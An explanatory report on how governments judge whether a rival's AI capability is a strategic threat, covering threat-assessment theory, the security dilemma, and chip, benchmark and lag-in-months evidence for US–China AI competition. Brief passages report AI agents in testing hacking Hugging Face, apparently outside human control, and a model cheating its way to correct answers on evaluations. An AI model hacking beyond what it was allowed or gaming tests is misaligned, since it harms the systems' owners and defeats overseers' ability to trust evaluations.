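# How States Assess Whether an Emerging AI Capability Is a Strategic Threat

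## What makes a new capability a strategic threat?

Threat assessment is the part of security policy in which a government judges whether another actor or a technology could do it serious harm. Scholars of international relations call the resulting judgement threat perception, whether or not it proves correct. Many threats are limited. For example, a state can survive a rival's theft of a weapons design. A strategic threat endangers a state's survival, its independence or its place in the balance of power, which is the distribution of military and economic strength among states.

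Artificial intelligence makes this judgement unusually hard. Suppose a government learns that a rival's laboratory has trained a much better model. The advance might only improve a translation service, or it might expose the government's own networks to attack. Conclusive evidence may come only after it is too late to respond effectively. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) warns that waiting for definitive evidence may itself carry risks. Acting early is also risky, because an alarmed response can turn a competitor into an enemy.

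### The technology in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the possible gap between it and people to the gap between people and frogs or fieldmice. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, which are the learned numbers that encode the model's abilities.

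As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). They work as agents, using software tools to carry out long series of steps, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also helped solve famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Some can break into computers. In July, OpenAI agents being tested hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to an August investigation by the independent evaluator METR. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the strongest of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months.

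Public models show a foreign analyst only some of what a country's AI labs can do. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they have released. American analysts face the same problem with China. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec notes that China also runs models outsiders cannot see, so the real gap between the two countries may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

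### Capability times intent

The best-known rule for turning such scraps into a judgement dates from 1958. The political scientist J. David Singer proposed it in an article on disarmament, and Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the version that defence analysts still use back to him:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability and intent are both the observer's estimates, and their product is zero if either one is. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. In Greenhough's account, the Cold War ended because the hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

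A state can misjudge a rival's intent and capability at the same time. The National Defence College (2021) of the United Arab Emirates recalls that Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, thought China would not attack a fellow socialist country and could not get through the Himalayas in any case. If threat is intent multiplied by capability, his two beliefs implied almost no threat, but China did attack.

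Multiplying capability by hostile intent can mislead even when both estimates are good. In an invented example, capability is scored from 0 to 10 and hostile intent is a probability. Rival A has middling forces (4) and a 50 per cent chance of hostility, so its threat score is 2. Rival B has overwhelming capability (10) but looks friendly, with a 5 per cent chance of hostility, so its score is 0.5. By this formula, A is four times as great a threat as B.

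Replacing the scores with losses reverses the order of A and B. The state would lose a border province, worth 10 units, if A attacked, and its independence, worth 1,000, if B attacked. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 × 10 = 5 from A and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 from B. Harm jumps near the top of the capability scale instead of rising in proportion to the score, because a conquered state cannot go back and correct its estimate.

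A defender of Singer can fix the calculation by measuring capability in harm from the start, but the assessment of B then depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent estimate. If the analyst had estimated half a per cent, B would have scored the same as A. An intelligence service probably could not reliably tell those two figures apart when estimating what a foreign government will want.

Intent also changes over time. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that leaders who are content today cannot commit their successors, or even themselves, to remaining so. If the chance of a hostile turn is 2 per cent each year, it is about one in three over twenty years. A state that acquires the means to take something may also start to want it, so capability can affect intent even though the formula treats them as separate quantities.

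How much a government should worry about small probabilities also depends on its resilience. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and still stop it in time. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would already have been in grave danger by then. Americans disagreed about their own country's resilience when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists uses a longer formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which at least accounts for resilience separately.

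People disagree about how capable AI is. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion into three camps. The first sees present systems as overhyped, the second sees them as a powerful but "normal" technology that spreads over decades, and the third sees them as a step towards autonomous systems that may exceed human control. Officials from different camps could read the same intelligence about a rival's new model and rate its capability very differently.

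### Walt's four sources of threat

Singer's formula leaves out distance and what a rival's forces are good for. Stephen Walt, a political scientist now at Harvard, added both in a 1985 article and a 1987 book. He concluded that states balance against threats, and that power is only one ingredient of a threat. As he recounts in Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), he wanted to explain why rich and capable countries such as West Germany, Japan and Britain allied with the United States during the Cold War. The United States was the strongest power, and the prevailing theory held that states band together against the strongest power. The Soviet Union was weaker, but it was closer to these countries, its army was suited to conquest and its ideology was aggressive.

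*Threat Perception in International Relations* (Miguel, 2013) lists the four sources of threat from Walt's book: aggregate power (population, industry, armed forces and technology), geographic proximity, offensive capability and offensive intentions. Walt thinks the theory has held up well, though he admits he is not the most objective judge. He cites Finland and Sweden, which gave up long-standing neutrality to join NATO because Russia, though weaker than the Soviet Union had been, was more willing to take risks. *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Walt, 2026) applies the same reasoning to other countries' reactions to Donald Trump's threats.

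Walt had armies in mind, and each of his sources changes somewhat when the capability is software.

Aggregate power is the easiest factor to apply to AI. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes AI as an enabler of other fields, including robotics, cyber operations, hypersonic flight and the tracking of objects in space. An analyst who counts AI as just one more of a rival's assets will therefore miss much of what it adds to the rival's power. Unlike planes or missiles, AI also "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and two governments may look at the same rival and disagree about who is ahead.

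Proximity matters much less than it once did, because an attack over a network can start on any continent. The sea that gave Britain time in 1815 does not protect a power grid connected to the internet. Location still matters for hardware, since a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan and missiles can hit data centres, which cannot be moved. A reasonable substitute for distance might be access, meaning whose networks a rival can enter and whose chips and models a country depends on.

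Of Walt's factors, offensive capability fits AI least well. Walt could ask whether an army had the tanks and transport to invade, but the same AI tool often serves both attackers and defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which a system attacks a network to find its weak points. A defender can use the results to repair those weak points, and an intruder can use them to get in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive abilities and shift the advantage between attackers and defenders in ways that are sometimes hard to predict.

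Dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, are much older than AI. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms* argues that AI is a special case because it both spreads widely and can destroy. It contrasts AI with railways, which spread everywhere but had no destructive potential, and with nuclear technology, which is destructive but under fairly secure government control. This contrast understates the military importance of railways. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about rival lines towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author counted a British line as a defensive advantage and a Russian line as an offensive one. He considered what would happen if one or both sides built a line, but not if neither did.

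Offensive intentions, the last of the four, are hard to infer from the technology. Tanks massed at a border suggest a purpose, but a data centre can use the same chips to plan hospital rotas and to search for flaws in foreign software. And because private companies build the leading models, a rival government may not yet have decided what it wants from a system that one of its firms has just trained. Inspecting the model will seldom be enough to infer intentions, though states have other ways of doing so.

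### The security dilemma

The Seistan memorandum is a small example of what the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No world government protects states from one another, so each must protect itself, and many of the steps it takes to do so make others less safe. The others respond, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a fight. Jervis's main example is the Royal Navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. British ministers correctly saw a German navy as a weapon against Britain, but they often overlooked that their own navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

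Governments that do not understand the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty, and a senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. A state that thinks this way about its own AI programme will take a rival's alarm as proof of hostile intent.

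Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without frightening others. The second is whether attack or defence has the advantage. When attack has it, states cannot wait for clear evidence of a threat, because the war may be over before their factories catch up. Offensive and defensive AI tools are hard to tell apart, at least in cyber operations, and experts disagree about which side AI will favour. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that it will favour attackers, for instance by enabling new biological weapons or exposing nuclear submarines. They contrast these analysts with the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to work even against a superintelligence.

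What states believe about a capability matters as much as what it can actually do. Before 1914, most European decision-makers thought the attacker would win quickly, and they armed, made alliances and mobilised accordingly. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, their soldiers would have rushed for their own trenches. Similarly, fear of an AI-enabled first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if such a strike would fail.

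The diagnosis also has support in China. Xiao's commentary *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Tsinghua University, finds many characteristics of Herz's dilemma in the AI competition between China and the United States.

### Content and discontented states

A pure security dilemma requires two status quo powers, which are states broadly content with the existing distribution of power and rules. Revisionist powers want to change them. Walt counts Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and arguably Italy as revisionist after the First World War, and he thinks the diplomats of the 1920s failed partly because they underestimated the conflicts this would bring. The political scientist Kenneth Organski also classified states by strength. In his account, powerful, dissatisfied states start the world wars, while weak, dissatisfied states can do little about their grievances.

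John Mearsheimer, the leading "offensive realist", rejects this distinction. He holds that every great power is revisionist because none feels safe until it dominates. If he is right, Singer's intent term is high for any strong state, and the analyst may as well look at capability alone. Miguel reports that most classical and defensive realists, including Jervis, distinguish fearful states from expansionist ones, because fearful states can reach agreements with each other that an expansionist would exploit.

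A state's behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it seeks security or expansion. In 1799 the French government wanted only to keep what the Revolution had already won, but it went on the offensive because it saw no other way to break the coalition against it. The motive made no difference to France's neighbours. A government that pushed to build the most powerful AI purely out of fear that someone else would build it first would put its rivals in much the same position.

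### Two ways to get the response wrong

A government that has assessed a rival must still choose between firmness and conciliation, and the wrong choice can create the danger it was meant to prevent. Jervis described both errors, misplaced firmness and misplaced conciliation, in a 1976 book. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, compares them.

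In the spiral model, one state punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the other is frightened or angry and becomes more hostile. The first decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more, and two countries with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to improve the other side's behaviour, but the other side infers that its threats worked and asks for more. When the first state finally stands firm, its opponent no longer believes the warning and goes too far. Conciliation is the remedy in the first case and firmness in the second, and using the wrong one makes the problem worse. Jervis's example of this mistake is British policy towards Hitler. British leaders had concluded from the First World War that insecure states need reassurance, and they applied that lesson to an aggressor.

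According to the handout, firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will read any concession as weakness. The handout also lists three conditions that make concessions riskier: the other side is strong, its claims are illegitimate, or the concession is cumulative, meaning that it makes the next demand easier to enforce.

Advanced chips look cumulative in this sense because they train better models, which help to design the next generation of both chips and models. This is a reason to withhold them from a rival. But a frightened status quo power, cut off from chips, would probably spend heavily on making its own and treat the embargo as proof of hostility, as the spiral model predicts. An ambitious power would also spend heavily, so observers could not tell from the spending alone which kind of power the rival is.

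Jervis suggests that states that cannot be sure of each other can break a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side sees whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it has not. He thought that wars between states satisfied with the status quo would be much more common if international politics did not usually work this way. The method works only if no single step is decisive, and people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly doubt that this will remain true.

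## How do states measure a rival's AI capability?

A government that fears a rival will take a decisive step in AI can estimate the rival's progress from its inputs (chips, electricity, money and researchers), its models' test results, and how its companies and armed forces use those models. Inputs are visible earliest. Use is most closely tied to the harm the government fears, but by the time it is visible, there may be little time to respond.

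### Chips, power, money and people

A large AI data centre covers a big site, draws a lot of electricity and gives off heat, so satellite images can show where it is and roughly how much power it uses. Trade records help analysts estimate how many chips it holds. A lab needs the chips before it can train a model, so this evidence can be available months before any test scores.

Chip stockpiles and data center buildings reveal much less about how a rival uses its chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. Analysts can also underestimate a rival if they watch the buildings and miss a better model design. The commentary recommends tracking talent, energy, new algorithms, new architectures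 and ways of learning from less data.

Even perfect intelligence about a rival's hardware would leave its AI capability uncertain, because what a lab can train depends roughly on its computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power. Suppose analysts know a rival's computing power to within 10 per cent, but know only that its methods are between one and three times as efficient as their own country's. Their highest estimate of what the rival can train would be almost four times their lowest, and knowing its computing power exactly would only reduce that to three times.

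A company's finances are also an unreliable guide to its AI capability. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and at $65 billion by mid-July, but a share price mostly reflects news that foreign governments have already seen. Researchers' publication records are also hard to interpret. A scientist who stops publishing may have joined a secret state project, or just a company that guards its trade secrets.

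### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which showed that estimates based on chips can be wrong. The United States had restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, and an analyst who assumed that China would train models on its limited supply using American methods would have expected such a model later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms. AI Frontiers quotes a Cipher Brief article reporting that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggests that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

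Estimates of how far China lagged in the winter of 2024–25 differ widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index of model ability and finds that the gap between open-weight and closed models was widest, at nearly ten months, around the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and finds that the gap was narrowest a month later, at the release of R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. A government that looked at the first index in December could have concluded that China was most of a year behind.

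Chips still matter after R1, because a lab with more of them can adopt DeepSeek's methods and build a more capable model. But it was a mistake to assume that a given number of chips would always produce the same capability.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a smaller example of the same lesson in August 2026. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain to post-training, the training a developer adds after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. Post-training needs chips too, but a data centre doing it would look much the same in satellite images as one answering customers' questions.

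### Testing the models themselves

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so a foreign agency can download and test them. Intelligence services could seldom do this with Soviet missiles. In the United States, the testing is done by CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release.

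One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen flags mark the possible achievements, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code, and the score is the percentage of available flags the model captures. The table gives some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

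| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
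| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The tests in the bottom two rows are now so easy that they no longer separate the models, and an analyst who read only those rows would wrongly think that China had caught up. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 is more than sixteen points behind the nearest American model, and the margin of error is about one point.

Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data. CAISI keeps PortBench private, which helps prevent this. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated test of its own. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern among open-weight models more widely, with a lag of about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

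CAISI combines its test results using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91 per cent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 of February 2026. The method allows comparison of models given different tests, but a single number hides the unevenness shown in the table.

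Evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had been more alarming. They put GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results and ExploitBench's may both be right, because the companies tested the model on investigating security problems and finding flaws, whereas ExploitBench tests turning a known flaw into an attack.

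Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, that is, trained it on those models' answers. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If the suggestion is true, the scores still measure what the model can do, but they are weaker evidence of how fast Z.ai could advance without American models to learn from.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the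 leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that such scores can mislead, because an evaluator who does not check how a model reached its answers may record cheating as skill.

### Can an American agency grade Chinese models fairly?

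CAISI is part of the US government, and the United States is one of the two main competitors in AI. American officials might want Chinese models to look weak so that customers prefer American ones, or dangerous so that Congress supports tighter export controls.

Some of CAISI's choices favoured the American models. It ran them without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, to measure their full capability. That is reasonable for a comparison of national capability, but it overstates what an ordinary user or a foreign hacker could get from the models. Outsiders cannot repeat these runs or PortBench.

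CAISI made other choices that helped GLM-5.2. It used the settings that Z.ai recommends, including a prompt for mathematics tests; without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests to check that the model was running properly. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, a Chinese university that doubts the results on the public tests can run those tests itself.

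Agreement from other testers is better evidence than good procedure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had picked as its equal. But Britain is an American ally, and the two institutes work together, as they did on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

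Z.ai has the opposite interest, in making GLM-5.3 look strong, so its own figures showing the model behind are especially useful. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. So the claim that the best American models were ahead at hacking does not depend on trusting CAISI. The size of the lead is less certain. AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

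### The gap in months

Scores on a dozen tests are hard to present to a minister, so analysts often convert them into a time gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. He takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat it, and counts the days between them. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Raschka puts the gap at about three months.

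Even for the same model and index, the result depends on the date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but the company had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting to that day gives 52. The figure then grows by one every day until another open-weight model does better, even if no lab does anything new. Willison also quotes a different Artificial Analysis score, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Fable 5.1 (55 to 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58).

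Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a longer gap for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The two estimates differ partly because they describe different models, as Epoch published its figure on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Raschka's index also covers general ability, while Epoch's covers only cyber skills. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in those skills when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, and such jumps widen the gap until the trailing models make similar gains.

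It would be wrong to infer that China is always further behind in hacking than in general. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Estimates for that one model, which leave out any difference between models, vary by a factor of two:

| Estimate for GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
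| Cyber skills, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

The long attacks in the last row take place on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats these tests as weaker evidence than its short tasks, because it has fewer such networks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

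A gap in months also describes the past, because it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's current position. AISI made this point in the summer, when it measured a lag of four to seven months (down from six to ten in 2025) but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jumps of April. They repeated them fairly quickly, and in late September, about five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, finds Moonshot's model comparable to one from June and concludes that the gap has broadly held.

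The length of a lead in months also doesn't show how much it matters. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. That lag equaled eight points, which Epoch AI likens to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were twice as fast, the same four months would equal about sixteen points.

### What developers hold back

All these estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Axios's report of 24 November on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI points the same way. The correction is simple to write down:

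True gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Each delay is the time between a lab first having a model of a given level and releasing one. With the public gap at three months, if the American labs wait four months and the Chinese lab waits one, the true gap is six months. If the American labs wait one month and the Chinese lab waits four, there is no gap. These delays are hypothetical, and an outsider has to guess the real ones. American officials can at least ask American companies about their delays, but they would have to rely on spies or leaks to learn about those of Chinese labs, as Chinese officials would for American labs.

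Raschka's figure is also a problematic measure of China's position because he compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the best open-weight models happen to be Chinese. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Judged only by open-weight models, the United States would appear to be about three months behind China. An index of open-weight models will also omit a Chinese lab's strongest model if the lab keeps it closed.

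Developers can also lower a score on purpose. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working attack code and then reduced that ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers the company's frankness about this unusual for a product launch. Without that disclosure, a foreign agency testing the published weights would have taken the reduced ability as the limit of what Moonshot could do. The company knows how to build the stronger version and could presumably do so again, for itself or its government.

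### AI in use

Tests also leave out much of what matters in a real operation. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model may do better there than it would against a well-defended ministry. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing can understate the danger, because attackers combine a model with tools and software that let it act by itself. The argument is sound, although Booz Allen is a defence contractor and gains from such warnings.

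Evidence that a rival has used an AI system helps states measure its capability, because it shows that the rival can make the whole system work against real targets. Booz Allen writes that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly deployed autonomous hacking systems against several government organisations in an Asian country. Such evidence is typically uncertain, because victims notice only some attacks, probably the clumsier ones, and may not be able to prove who was responsible.

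The attacker may also have used somebody else's model. In 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that its own model, Claude, had carried out almost entirely by itself, and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign was poor evidence of what Chinese labs could build, though it was good evidence of what the group could do.

Armed forces leave other traces, such as procurement notices, exercises and parades. A contract shows what a military wants, but the system may never work, and generals have reasons to show off weak weapons and hide strong ones. Civilian industry is more open, since companies advertise their products and report their sales. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. But customers may choose a model for its price rather than its capability. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with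 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Low prices also matter to an assessor because they let a state or a gang afford more attacks. In October, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Whether wide use increases national power is a separate question, but little use today is weak evidence of little capability, since armies and companies often take years to adopt technology that already works.

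### Why missiles are easier to count

States can learn a good deal about what a rival could do in a war by counting its missiles, if they have some knowledge of the missiles' range and accuracy. This works because a missile does roughly one thing, its range does not change while it sits in its silo, and making another requires a factory. States learn almost nothing from counting AI models, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Computing power limits how many copies can work at once, so chips are still worth counting, even though they are a poor guide to how good each copy is. A model may also improve greatly in two months of post-training, as GLM-5.3 did, or when someone connects it to better tools.

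Algorithms are even harder to observe. An improved training method may exist only in a few pages of code and in the memories of a small team. AI Frontiers adds that the work is spread over many places. At least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and China has several leading companies. A breakthrough might also come so fast that a lab puts it to use before foreign analysts clearly understand it.

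AI Frontiers argues that American labs have poor security, so Chinese spies probably have an easier task than American spies. American spies face secretive Chinese companies with close ties to the state, but American analysts can study the models that those companies publish. Either government might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced, especially if it feared sabotage.

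Such errors are dangerous in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could go to war each believing it had a good chance of winning, and that one might not know the other had already broken into its systems. Better spying would reduce the uncertainty but can also raise tension. If an agent copies a lab's training methods to find out how advanced the lab is, the agent has also stolen them, and the lab's government cannot tell whether the purpose was assessment or theft.

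## When does an AI capability change the balance of power?

A model that can write attack code for a web browser is dangerous, but it does not by itself threaten any state's place in the balance of power. A rival would first have to use the model to build attacks that work against important targets, and do so before the defenders adapt. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank study of US-China rivalry, similarly argues that a state with AGI would still need to find valuable tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives, and that some attempts to convert AGI into power might fail.

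### Five routes from capability to danger

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists ways AGI might endanger a country. Mitre drew up the list with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND, and presented it to a US Senate subcommittee.

The most dramatic way an AI capability could change the balance of power is as a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive lead. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back over the network. The closest real case is probably Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, though Iran soon replaced them. Governments may react long before a wonder weapon exists. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its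 two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

AI could also shift power more broadly, as armed forces adopt it for many tasks at once. Drones have already had a similar effect. They helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow Russian advances, as James Fearon notes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

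Mitre also worries about a "malicious mentor" that teaches untrained people to make dangerous weapons. Until now, even trained people have found this hard. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and scientists, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. A good AI tutor might have helped it overcome those failures. Mitre grants that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building one, though AI agents may help with some of the practical steps too.

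The last two items on the list are AI that acts outside human control and instability while states race to build AGI. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a small example of the first. Missile defence is an older source of the same kind of instability. American missile defences could never have stopped a full Russian attack, but Fearon thinks Russian worries about them contributed to the development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

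Some of these problems would not move power from one state to another. An AI-assisted plague would threaten China as well as the United States, and Fearon thinks the two could have a common interest in preventing one, though controls would be difficult because the same tools have so many good uses. He considers this danger more pressing than wonder weapons or a general shift in power. He thinks neither of those is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race, mainly because nuclear weapons would still protect the state that fell behind.

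### What a decisive advantage would require

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define it as an advantage that covers "all levers of power" and lasts indefinitely, and they doubt that any state will achieve one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes such an advantage from "subnuclear dominance". A state with subnuclear dominance might be able to destroy a rival's critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons.

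People disagree about how large the lead would have to be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a few months could be decisive if AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a small lead would be enough. In its example, AI progress is divided into numbered levels, and a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. If that is right, a three-month gap, like the one Raschka measured, would matter a great deal only if AI advanced many levels in three months.

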